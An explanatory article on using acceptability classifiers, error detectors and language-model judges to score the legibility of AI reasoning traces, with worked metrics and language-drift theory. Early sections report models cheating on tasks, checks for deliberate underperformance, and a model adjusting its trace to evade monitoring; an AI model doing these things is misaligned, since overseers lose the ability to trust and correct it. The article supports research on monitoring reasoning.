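# Scoring the grammar and acceptability of AI reasoning text

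## Reasoning traces, grammar, and whether a reader can follow

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. In some recent models, parts of this text no longer read like ordinary prose. Words appear in senses nobody uses, sentences lack verbs, and occasionally a passage is gibberish. Computational linguists already have tools for evaluating human sentences. An acceptability classifier estimates how natural a sentence sounds, usually after training on examples that linguists have labelled. A grammatical error detector marks the wrong words in a text, usually after training on corrected essays by language learners. Researchers could run these tools on traces to flag reasoning that a person can no longer follow, but whether this can work depends on how closely grammar and understandability are related in this kind of text.

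### Who reads a trace, and why

Models generate reasoning traces the same way they generate other text. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains on his blog that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use special markers to separate their reasoning from the final answer, and a parser then sends the two to separate streams. He presumes that with closed models, a simple model redacts and summarises the reasoning before users see it. Anyone who wants to score raw traces therefore needs a model with downloadable weights or a developer's cooperation.

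The main reason to read reasoning traces is that they can show what a model is trying to do. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that its reasoning models learn, through reinforcement learning, to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes in a long internal chain of thought. If a model plans to cheat on a task, the plan may well appear in its reasoning. Before GPT-5's release, METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, used an AI reviewer on the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating.

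Developers have come to rely on reading traces for signs of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in September 2026 that this "has no good substitute now", in a post that The Stack quoted. He was worried about OpenAI's Astra model, whose traces the company had described as harder to monitor, partly because Astra could adjust its trace to avoid detection when told about the monitoring. This problem is different from garbled text, and grammar tools won't help with it, because a trace in perfect English can still hide a model's intentions.

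### Why training leaves the wording free

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model receives a problem and writes a trace and an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The wording of the trace does not affect the reward.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this observation into algebra. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the trace, $y$ the correct answer and $\pi$ the model, understood as a probability distribution over what it writes. The expected reward is the average, over problems, of

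$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

The trace appears only inside the sum. Suppose a model gets the right answer nine times in ten, whether its trace is clear or garbled. Its expected reward is 0.9 however often it writes clearly, so the reward doesn't favor either kind of trace.

Language drift is a model's movement, during training, away from the way people use words and sentences. Sullivan and Koller measure it as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution $P^{(HL)}$ of human language to the model:

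$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The divergence is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would probably write. In the toy case, if people nearly always write the clear trace, the wording alone contributes a drift of about $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of writing it. This drift is roughly 7 when $p$ is one in a thousand and 14 when it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The paper's first theorem generalises this by showing that, for any starting model and any task, there are sequences of models along which the expected reward never falls and the drift exceeds every bound.

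In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce example traces, and it does badly on the training objective if it gives them vanishing probability. The second theorem therefore puts a finite limit on the drift. That limit can still be large, because it depends on how far the examples are from human language. A developer who fine-tunes on strange traces should expect the model to produce strange traces.

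The first theorem is about what the reward permits. It counts any sequence of models whose reward never falls as a training run, including sequences that no real training algorithm would produce, whereas real runs start from a model that has already learned to imitate human text. Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that drift happens on tasks that the starting model cannot already solve. On those tasks, reinforcement learning has to find new behaviour, and new habits of language seem to come with it. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also developed different habits, so learning one model's dialect may not help a reader understand the next model.

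A third theorem makes a stronger claim, that capping drift always caps the achievable reward. It is weaker support for a trade-off between readability and performance than it seems, because the divergence covers answers as well as traces. A model that becomes certain of the right answer, where people would be unsure, moves away from the human distribution even if its trace is well written. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that a model which gives right answers after human-style wrong reasoning must have changed what the words mean. That is fair for problems people get wrong, but it doesn't show how much readability a developer would have to give up for performance in practice, and they leave that question open.

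### What degraded text looks like

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard early example of drift in reasoning traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning and described it in 2025, reporting "poor readability and language mixing", chiefly switches between English and Chinese. A penalty on mixing made the traces easier to read but the model somewhat worse at its tasks. Mixing is an awkward example of drift, though, because bilingual people also do it, as Sullivan and Koller note. A reader who knows both languages may have no trouble following the trace.

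GPT-5 provides a less ambiguous example. In METR's evaluation, its reasoning included a run of short lines with "But forging above", then some stray quotation marks, then "Ear illusions." A few lines later, the model wrote "Now final code steps:", as though it had just settled something, and perhaps it had. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that models performed considerably worse when the illegible parts of their traces were removed, so text that looks like noise to a person may still be useful to the model.

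Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reproduces an extreme example from training, part of a trace on a card puzzle that is full of skull emojis and strings such as "9♥-celled-at-t1-dig-⟸-needed-for-5♣". The reasoning began in understandable English and degraded as it went on, as happened in most of the long episodes on that puzzle. The model typically returned to a more normal register just before it called a tool or answered a person. Someone who plays solitaire can partly read the string, but would find several hundred such fragments in a row harder to follow. The string probably means that the nine of hearts goes into a holding cell while the player digs through the first column, and that the five of clubs depends on this.

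### How common it is

Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce text like this or whether only a few models write this way. Much of the argument is about o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that wrote things like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

Those who see o3 as the natural outcome argue that nothing rewards readable traces, so readability should decay unless a developer steps in. They point to R1-Zero, where DeepSeek did step in. They also distinguish o3's repetitive loops, which seem to come mostly from safety training late in its development, from the shift in what its words meant, which had begun earlier.

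The sceptics reply that traces from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others are far closer to ordinary English, including traces from models more capable than o3. On this view, o3 had an unlucky starting point, and OpenAI's later models may resemble it because they learned from its traces, in which case they aren't independent examples. Some odd text also doesn't look like an efficient private code. DeepSeek's V3.2 sometimes shortens "Dog" to "Dg" in its reasoning, which looks more like an imitation of human note-taking than compression, because "Dg" takes two tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and "Dog" takes one.

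The dispute continues because outsiders rarely know how a company treated its traces in training. A readable trace might mean that outcome rewards do little harm to wording, or that the company trained on tidy traces. If people who think outcome rewards damage wording can always appeal to hidden countermeasures, no readable trace could count against their theory. Sceptics who count readable traces as evidence against it are assuming that the company took no such countermeasures.

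Statements from June 2026 onwards don't settle it either. Sullivan and Koller, writing in October, describe drift in frontier models as increasing, and mention users who exchange tools for translating "Claudish", the prose style of Anthropic's Claude models, into English. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's thinking was denser than earlier models', generally because of jargon or telegraphic writing, but rarely almost completely illegible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports slightly more illegible thinking than in Claude Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. By that ordering, legibility has not declined with every new model. Variation within a model matters at least as much to anyone building a scorer, because unreadable passages were rare in Mythos 5 overall but routine in long attempts at one card puzzle.

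### Grammaticality, acceptability, followability

Grammaticality is whether a sentence obeys the rules of a language's grammar. Acceptability is how natural the sentence sounds to speakers. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, treat grammaticality as a theoretical property that nobody can observe directly. Researchers can observe acceptability by asking people to rate sentences, but the ratings depend on plausible meaning and ease of processing as well as grammar.

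A grammatical sentence can be hard to follow, and an ungrammatical one can be easy. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most people give up halfway through. "The key to the cabinets are missing" breaks a rule, and many readers don't notice. In large rating experiments, Lau and colleagues also found that people's judgements of acceptability spread along a scale rather than falling into two categories.

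Both properties differ from probability, which is used to define drift. Lau and colleagues compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". The two sentences are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word. A trace full of unusual words can therefore count as drifted even if none of its sentences are bad.

Followability is whether a competent reader can reconstruct the argument from the trace. Many papers call it legibility. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) frames it as the question "Can a human read and follow the reasoning" and separates it from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. A trace that is easy to follow can still leave out important reasoning. It can also be wrong, though a reader who can follow it is well placed to find the mistake. A competent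 reader must know the subject and be familiar with the problem, because a general reader couldn't follow even a clear proof in algebraic geometry.

In 1957, Noam Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to distinguish grammar from sense. Its word order is correct and its verb agrees with its noun, but it is nonsense. Reversing the words also makes it ungrammatical, as any English speaker can tell. Acceptability falls between grammar and sense, since people asked to rate Chomsky's sentence may well mark it down for its meaning.

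Reasoning traces pose a further problem because grammaticality and acceptability are properties of sentences, while an argument usually runs across several. A trace can get the meaning wrong and still be grammatical. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model on school arithmetic, and in a problem about the price of grooming a dog, it confused that price with the price of the dog, which the problem never gave and the solution didn't need.

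### Four kinds of reasoning text

Take an easy problem. Ana buys three train tickets at 12 euros each and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change does she get? Here are four invented lines of reasoning:

| | A reader can follow | A reader cannot follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-formed** | "Three tickets cost 36 euros, so Ana gets 14 euros back from her 50." | "Because the tickets already hold the change, the fifty settles among the three, and therefore 14 remains." |
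| **Ill-formed** | "3 tickets 36. Paid 50, back 14." | "Ticket of wanted fifty, three under the so back ear, 14." |

All four end in 14, so a program that checks only the answer would reward them equally.

A grammar tool checks whether text is well formed (the rows), but a person reading a trace cares whether they can follow it (the columns). A strict error detector would flag the clipped line in the bottom left, although people often write notes and recipes that way. It would probably pass the line in the top right, even though a reader can't follow it. A grammar score is useful here only to the extent that readers can follow most well-formed text and can't follow most ill-formed text.

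How well a grammar detector identifies passages that readers can't follow depends on the traces as much as on the detector. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages, 900 are clear prose, 80 are shorthand that a reader can follow, 10 are fluent nonsense and 10 are garbled. A detector that judges grammar perfectly would flag the 80 shorthand passages along with the 10 garbled ones, and would miss the fluent nonsense. If the same model wrote its shorthand out in full sentences, the detector would flag only the 10 garbled passages, but it would still miss the fluent nonsense.

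## Choosing a scorer: acceptability classifiers and error detectors

No tool scores grammar perfectly, and existing tools differ in what they count as bad grammar. Acceptability classifiers are trained mostly on linguists' example sentences, and error detectors mostly on language learners' essays. Neither kind of text closely resembles a reasoning trace, so this difference in training data probably matters more for scoring traces than a point or two of accuracy.

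### The corpus behind the classifiers

The standard training set for English acceptability classifiers is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). It contains 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including several syntax textbooks and an influential 1967 dissertation. Each sentence is labelled acceptable or unacceptable, normally according to the judgement of the linguist who published it, and about 70% are acceptable. Some labels are easy to predict, such as acceptable for "They can sing" and unacceptable for "many evidence was provided". Others look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the theory the sentence illustrates. For example, "The men would have been all working" is labelled acceptable, and "Usually, any lion is majestic" is labelled unacceptable.

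Linguists sometimes mark an example as doubtful rather than bad. Fewer than 3% of the examples had such a mark. Warstadt and colleagues dropped the mildest of these and labelled the others unacceptable, so the corpus has only two labels, acceptable and unacceptable.

To check whether other people share the published judgements, they also asked five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. The students agreed with the labels 86% of the time on average, and their majority vote contradicted 13% of the labels. Scanning errors in the source documents account for one or two percentage points of that 13%, and Warstadt and colleagues attribute the rest to missing context and differences of dialect. A classifier that matched the labels 95% of the time would therefore have learned some judgements particular to the linguists who made them, as well as something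 about English.

### From a sentence to a probability

Researchers usually build a classifier on an encoder, a language model that turns a whole sentence into numbers but doesn't write anything. A common choice is RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019. It was trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text, so it has learned a lot of grammar before it is trained on CoLA's labels. *COLA-GEC* (Yang and Qiu, 2025) used the usual design, a RoBERTa encoder with a classification layer on top, and its plain CoLA model reached 85.5% accuracy.

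The encoder splits the sentence into tokens and produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. RoBERTa also puts a marker at the start of the sentence, and the vector for this marker serves as a representation of the whole. The classification layer turns that vector into two scores, $\ell_1$ for acceptable and $\ell_0$ for unacceptable. The probability of "acceptable" depends on the difference between them:

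$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_1 - \ell_0)}}.$$

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is about 0.82.

Fine-tuning adjusts the classification layer and the encoder together. For each labelled sentence, the training program computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the linguist had called the sentence acceptable and 1.70 if not. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It usually goes through the whole training set a few times. CoLA sets aside 8,551 sentences for training and keeps the rest for tuning and testing.

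The classifier may need few of those labels. Warstadt and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that their classifiers learned much of what they could from only 300 sentences. They concluded that the labels mostly teach a classifier to use grammatical knowledge its encoder already has. They used the smaller encoders of 2018, but the result suggests that a few hundred labelled passages of reasoning could be enough to adapt a classifier to traces.

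An output of 0.82 is the estimated probability that a linguist would have labelled the sentence acceptable, not a measure of how natural it is. CoLA gives a slightly awkward sentence the same label as a hopeless one, so training doesn't reward the classifier for scoring the awkward one higher. Yang and Qiu's formula subtracts the two scores in the opposite order, so its result goes up as a sentence gets worse. Testing a downloaded classifier on an acceptable sentence such as "They can sing" helps show which direction its score runs.

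### What linguists' examples leave out

Linguists write examples to isolate one construction, so they use short sentences and plain vocabulary. Lau and colleagues point out that these sentences typically have under ten words and a single fault in one place. A bad passage of reasoning may have several faults, or a fault that only shows up three lines later.

CoLA also contains no fragments. Warstadt and colleagues wanted every item to be a sentence, so they expanded the ones that weren't. For example, the ungrammatical "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover", which keeps the error. Classifiers trained on CoLA therefore learn only from complete sentences, and their scores for a fragment like "Paid 50, back 14", which has no subject, are extrapolations.

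CoLA also has no mathematical texts among its 23 sources, and Warstadt and colleagues restricted its vocabulary to the 100,000 most common words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British speech and writing. They replaced "unscrews" with "detaches", for example, because "unscrews" wasn't on the list. A trace full of equations, variable names and playing-card symbols is very different from this text. The labels also apply to single sentences, so a classifier isn't trained to detect a "therefore" that doesn't follow from the sentence before. Researchers have still run CoLA classifiers on reasoning chains.

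CoLA deliberately leaves out bad examples that break only schoolroom rules, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. This helps with traces, because those rules have little to do with whether a reader can follow the text. CoLA also deliberately omits sentences like "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", which a reader can interpret but which describe something odd. It does include a narrower kind of nonsense, such as "Kim persuaded it to rain", where the verb needs an object that can be persuaded. The invented line about tickets that "already hold the change" is more like the ladder sentence, so a CoLA classifier has seen few examples like it in training.

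### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Because about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, a program that passes everything is right about 70% of the time. Researchers therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for this. It uses four counts. Let $TP$ be the acceptable sentences that the classifier passes and $FN$ the acceptable ones it rejects. Let $TN$ be the unacceptable sentences it rejects and $FP$ the unacceptable ones it passes. Then

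$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the labels, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Suppose a test set has 70 acceptable sentences and 30 unacceptable ones. A classifier passes 63 of the acceptable sentences and rejects 7. It rejects 18 of the unacceptable sentences and passes 12. It is right 81 times in 100, and its coefficient is

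$$\frac{63 \times 18 - 12 \times 7}{\sqrt{75 \times 70 \times 30 \times 25}} = \frac{1050}{1984} \approx 0.53.$$

A program that passes all 100 sentences has an accuracy of 70%. Because it rejects none, the formula's denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined, so researchers record it as 0 by convention. Many papers multiply the coefficient by 100, so Yang and Qiu's 63.49 for their plain CoLA classifier means 0.63. The five doctoral students averaged 0.70.

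The coefficient depends on how common unacceptable sentences are. Suppose the same classifier, which passes 90% of acceptable sentences and rejects 60% of unacceptable ones, is run on 1,000 sentences of which only 50 are unacceptable. It correctly rejects 30 of these and wrongly rejects 95 acceptable sentences. The coefficient drops to 0.33, and about three in four of the rejected sentences are acceptable. A coefficient measured on CoLA will therefore overstate a classifier's performance on text where unacceptable sentences are much rarer.

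A classifier's score also depends on where the test sentences come from. The best classifier in Warstadt and colleagues' original experiments scored 0.34 on new sentences from the publications it had trained on, and 0.28 on sentences from other linguistics publications. Encoders have improved a great deal since then, but the drop is striking because both sets of test sentences came from linguistics publications.

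Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, object to using the Matthews coefficient for continuous scores. The coefficient needs yes-or-no verdicts, so someone has to choose a cutoff first. With a cutoff of 0.5, sentences scored 0.51 and 0.99 both pass. Niu and Penn prefer the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no label and a continuous score. Their advice makes sense for anyone who plans to average sentence scores over a trace, because the average depends on differences between scores that a cutoff would erase.

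### Scoring acceptability without labels

Lau and colleagues' method needs no labelled examples. Since they found that people's ratings form a continuous scale, they wanted a score that does so as well, and they took it from the probability that a language model gives a sentence. Raw probability won't do, because it falls as sentences get longer and as words get rarer. They therefore tried various corrections. The simplest divides the log probability by the number of words:

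$$\text{Mean LP}(s) = \frac{\log p_M(s)}{|s|}.$$

Another, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, also subtracts what the sentence would get from its word frequencies alone:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p_M(s) - \log p_u(s)}{|s|}.$$

Here $p_M$ is the model's probability for the sentence $s$, $|s|$ is its length in words, and $p_u$ is the product of the frequencies of its words.

In an invented example, "I saw a cat" has a log probability of −16 and "I saw a yak" has −21, so the averages per word are −4 and −5.25. If the log probabilities from word frequencies alone are −24 and −29, SLOR is 2 for both sentences, which removes the penalty for the rare word "yak".

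Lau and colleagues tested these scores on 2,500 sentences from English Wikipedia. They introduced errors by machine-translating many of the sentences into another language and back, then asked online workers to rate the results. With their best model, a small neural network, raw log probability correlated at 0.44 with the average rating, and SLOR at 0.57. An individual person's ratings correlated at around 0.75 with everyone else's. On 133 examples from a syntax textbook, however, SLOR from the same network correlated at 0.25, which was worse than raw log probability. SLOR's correction suits long sentences with varied errors better than short textbook examples, and reasoning traces with errors are probably more like the long sentences.

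Warstadt and colleagues compared a score of this kind with their own classifiers on CoLA. The score was based on the most surprising word in each sentence, adjusted for word frequency, and they fitted a cutoff to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. This method scored 0.25 on the sources the classifiers had trained on and 0.24 on other sources, while the best classifier scored 0.34 and 0.28. The method's result barely dropped on the other sources because it had no CoLA training to overfit.

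This stability would be useful for traces, which are very different from the sentences in CoLA. A user could also choose a language model trained on plenty of mathematics. Using the model that wrote the trace would be a mistake, because that model assigns high probability to its own odd habits. A model trained on many traces might have the same problem.

There is a deeper difficulty with probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, describe a sentence as the result of two things, a message $m$ and whether the writer expresses it grammatically, $g$:

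$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

A sentence with an unlikely message has a low probability even if its grammar is perfect. The older language model GPT-2 gives a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Probability was informative about grammaticality when the two sentences in a pair had nearly the same meaning and only one was grammatical. When they compared unmatched sentences, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical ones overlapped heavily.

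A sentence in a trace has no matched partner to compare it with. SLOR removes the effect of rare words, but it can still give a low score to a grammatical sentence that makes a surprising claim in common words. Reasoning about a hard problem often includes such claims.

### How error detectors work

An error detector labels each word as right or wrong. In "She buy two ticket at station", a typical detector would mark "buy", "ticket" and "station" as wrong, which is three of the six words. "Station" is marked because "the" is missing before it, and a missing word is usually marked on the word after the gap. A detector can have much the same structure as an acceptability classifier, with an encoder underneath, but its classification layer works on every token's vector, not just the one for the whole sentence.

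Some detectors also name the type of error. Here they would report a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, a noun that should be plural, and a missing determiner (a word such as "the" or "a"). The names come from the people who annotated the training essays. According to *JFLEG* (2017), annotators used 27 error codes in one well-known corpus and about 80 in another.

Nearly all the training text comes from people learning English. *Recent Trends in the Use of Deep Learning Models* (2020) lists the main English collections. One has 1,244 answers from the First Certificate in English, a Cambridge exam. Another, NUCLE, has 1,400 essays by students at the National University of Singapore. A third comes from Lang-8, a website where people correct each other's writing. The exception is LOCNESS, which has about 400 essays by native English-speaking undergraduates from Britain and America.

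Error detectors become good at finding the particular mistakes that learners make. Yang and Qiu report that in a standard test set of 1,312 sentences from student essays, determiners account for 11.4% of the errors, prepositions for 11.7% and word choice for 14.4%. Detectors are therefore trained on many examples of missing articles. Articles are also among the first things people drop when they take notes, so clipped reasoning is an obvious source of false alarms.

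### Detecting errors by correcting them

Another way to detect errors is to have a program correct the text and then count the changes. If the corrector turns the example into "She buys two tickets at the station", a second program lines up the two versions and finds three edits. ERRANT, which Yang and Qiu used for English and German, aligns the versions and labels each edit by type. The number of edits per hundred words serves as an error rate.

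*Encode Errors* (2026) describes two main designs for correctors. A sequence-to-sequence model writes out the corrected sentence from scratch, as if translating bad English into good. A sequence-to-edit model tags each word of the original with an operation such as keep, delete or replace. When measuring a trace, tagging has the advantage of staying close to the original text. A sequence-to-sequence model can turn garbled text into a sensible sentence with a meaning the original never had, and an edit count won't show this.

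The edit count depends on whether the corrector fixes only errors or also improves fluency. Most training corpora use minimal correction, meaning annotators change as little as they can. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) gives an example where the minimal correction only inserts "to" before "explain", while a fluent one also changes "explain" to "tell you about", because that is what people say. A corrector that also edits for fluency will report more errors in the same trace, and many of them will be matters of style.

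*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) reports that dedicated correctors make fairly reliable changes but miss many errors, while language models find more errors but also change text that was already correct. Both kinds of corrector may be less consistent than their test scores imply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoCoGEC* that performance often drops sharply when the text around an error changes slightly or gets longer. The number of edits in one line of a trace may therefore depend on how much of the trace the corrector is given.

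Rule-based checkers are the oldest option. People write patterns for errors, such as the same word twice in a row or "a" before a vowel sound, and the program reports every match along with its rule. LanguageTool, an open-source checker, has thousands of patterns for English. The same text always gives the same result, and checking it takes very little compute. But nobody can write a rule for every way a sentence can go wrong, and Yang and Qiu note that early systems handled errors involving several interdependent words poorly. A line such as "Ticket of wanted fifty, three under the so back ear, 14" might match no pattern.

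### Precision, recall and F0.5

Researchers judge detectors and correctors by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. If a text has 100 errors and a detector raises 50 alarms, 30 of them correct, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.3. The field combines the two in a score called F0.5, which counts precision more heavily:

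$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times P \times R}{0.25 \times P + R} = \frac{1.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.3}{0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.3} = 0.5.$$

Swapping the numbers, so that precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.6, lowers the score to 0.33. The preference for precision comes from teaching, where a learner may pick up something false from a wrong correction but is no worse off if an error goes uncorrected.

Someone reading traces for safety may prefer recall to precision, since overlooking an unreadable passage could be the worse mistake. Tools tuned for F0.5 tend to leave doubtful text alone. The best English corrector in Yang and Qiu's experiments had a precision of 0.80 on the standard test set but a recall of only 0.49. It found about half of the errors that annotators had marked, even on the kind of essays it was made for, so a low edit count on a trace is weak evidence that the trace is clean.

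Correct answers are also less clear-cut here than in most measurements. To compute either number, researchers compare the tool's edits with an annotator's, and a good correction the annotator didn't think of may count as a mistake.

### Asking a language model

The most obvious approach today is to ask a large language model whether a sentence is acceptable. For a long time this worked less well than the models' fluent writing would suggest. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that base models, which have only learned to predict text, seem unable to give explicit judgements, although one can recover the judgements from their probabilities. Hu and colleagues explain this difference by noting that a model needs to know what "grammatical" means, as well as knowing the grammar, to answer the question. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) found a further cause of poor judgements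 in models that do answer. They typically begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, which tends to hide the feature that made the original bad.

*Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on CoLA and similar corpora in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Each model saw one sentence, with no examples, and chose between "Acceptable" and "Unacceptable". On English sentences from CoLA's main sources, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Matthews coefficient of 0.74, and a BERT classifier that other researchers had trained on CoLA reached 0.73. On sentences from CoLA's other sources, the classifier fell to 0.57, while most of the language models scored between 0.65 and 0.69.

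So the large models roughly matched a specialist on the kind of data it was trained on and did better than it on other data. They also scored close to the doctoral students' 0.70, which leaves little room to measure improvement on CoLA. Its sentences have been public since 2018, and some of the models may have been trained on them, labels included.

Two of the eight were reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Both derive from Qwen2.5-32B, so each can be compared directly with its base model. Across the seven test sets, the reasoning model had the higher Matthews coefficient in only two of 14 comparisons, by 0.012 and 0.003. Xing and colleagues reproduce a case where the extra thinking didn't help. The model was judging "Mary listens to the Grateful Dead, she gets depressed", which CoLA counts as acceptable. It noticed that a comma joins two full clauses and recalled seeing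 sentences like this in informal writing, but rejected the sentence because formal English forbids it. This is the kind of schoolroom rule that Warstadt and colleagues had kept out of CoLA. Traces are full of clauses joined by commas, so a judge that applied this rule would flag many sentences needlessly.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 more recent models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and other developers. Professional linguists wrote the test, which has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error. It includes only sentences that at least two of five current models misjudged, and the final selection favoured those that the most models misjudged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.36, and the typical model did no better than chance. The models re-tested on errors not selected for difficulty scored between 0.68 and 0.94.

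Reasoning helped most of the models. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 at high effort. A few models got much worse, including Mistral Small 4, whose score fell by 0.28. The 2025 finding that reasoning brings no advantage therefore no longer holds in general, though it is still worth checking whether reasoning helps the model one plans to use. Most models also tended to accept sentences that contained errors. Verdicts on the hard sentences varied between runs. At default settings, a model's best and worst of three runs in one language typically differed by 22 percentage points of accuracy.

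M-GATE tests the formal standard of each language, which is roughly what CoLA leaves out. Its English sentences cover points such as the subjunctive after "lest". A model may fail on these and still judge well whether a trace is readable, while a high scorer may be too strict.

Burkert and colleagues paid between about 2 cents and 240 dollars to have a model judge the full set of 3,000 sentences. The most expensive run cost 8 cents a sentence, so a trace of 2,000 sentences would cost 160 dollars at that rate. That run scored lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash with minimal reasoning, which cost 23 cents for the full set.

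### COLA-GEC: joining the two tasks

Classifiers and correctors need much of the same knowledge, but researchers have mostly developed them separately. In COLA-GEC, Yang and Qiu use each to train the other. To improve the classifier, they took pairs of sentences from correction corpora and labelled the original unacceptable and the corrected version acceptable. This gave them 28,000 more English training sentences on top of CoLA's 8,551. The Matthews coefficient on CoLA rose from 0.635 to 0.656 and accuracy from 85.5% to 88.1%, or about 13 more of the 516 test sentences classified correctly.

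In the other direction, the classifier scores the corrector's output during training. If $u$ is the probability that a correction is still unacceptable and $A$ is the classifier's accuracy, training multiplies the corrector's usual loss by $\sqrt{A \cdot u}$. A correction with $u = 0.9$ gets three times the weight of one with $u = 0.1$, so the corrector learns most from its bad attempts. This raised the F0.5 of a basic English corrector from 0.541 to 0.592, and that of a stronger one from 0.701 to 0.708.

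In Yang and Qiu's experiments, the stronger corrector's F0.5 fell slightly on both English test sets with a classifier trained on CoLA alone, though they write that even this classifier brought notable gains. F0.5 rose only with a classifier also trained on learners' errors. CoLA's examples, which come from linguists, apparently don't teach a model much about learners' mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to help more with the oddities of reasoning models.

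The combined classifier was trained on longer and messier sentences than CoLA's, which is an advantage for scoring traces. But its training data also includes "unacceptable" sentences whose only error is a comma or a missing article, so it may penalize shorthand more than a plain CoLA classifier would.

### Which scorer to use

A CoLA classifier is a reasonable first choice for a large number of traces because it takes little compute and gives every sentence a comparable number. A corrector that names its edits is more useful for working out why a passage scored badly, because the user can ignore missing articles and see whether any other errors remain, which isn't possible with a single probability. A large language model handles unfamiliar text best, but anyone paying for one could ask it directly whether the reasoning can be followed. A grammar score would then be worth using only if it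 were cheaper or more consistent.

| Scorer | What it returns | Unit | Training text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA classifier | Probability that a linguist would accept the sentence | Sentence | Linguists' examples, on top of an encoder's general text | Low; runs on an ordinary computer |
| COLA-GEC classifier | The same kind of probability, with learners' errors among the bad examples | Sentence | Linguists' examples and corrected essays | Low |
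| SLOR | A number with no fixed range, higher for more acceptable sentences | Sentence | Unlabelled text | One pass through a language model, plus a table of word frequencies |
| Error detector | A right-or-wrong label, sometimes with an error type | Word | Mostly corrected learner essays | Low |
| Corrector with edit count | A corrected text and a list of edits | Edit | Mostly corrected learner essays | Moderate, higher if it rewrites every sentence |
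| Rule-based checker | The rule that matched and where | Word or phrase | None; people write the rules | Close to nothing |
| Prompted language model | A verdict, with reasons on request | Sentence or passage | General text and further training | From under a thousandth of a cent to 8 cents a sentence in M-GATE |

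## Preparing a trace and turning sentence scores into one number

Most scorers work on one sentence at a time, but a reasoning trace can run to hundreds of lines and mix prose with algebra, code and notes. Before scoring a trace, evaluators have to split it into pieces and decide what to do with everything that isn't English. Afterwards, they have to combine the scores. These choices matter because the same garbled passage can count as 3% or 25% of a trace, depending on where the splits fall.

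### Cutting the trace

Researchers who study traces usually cut them into steps, which can be several sentences long. *TRACES* (2026) lists four methods: cutting by token or sentence, cutting at paragraph breaks, having the model write special separator tokens, and asking a model to mark the steps. It finds no agreement on what a step is. Paragraph breaks seem to be the most common choice, since reasoning models already put blank lines between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses them, but acknowledges that few people have tested whether they are the right place to cut.

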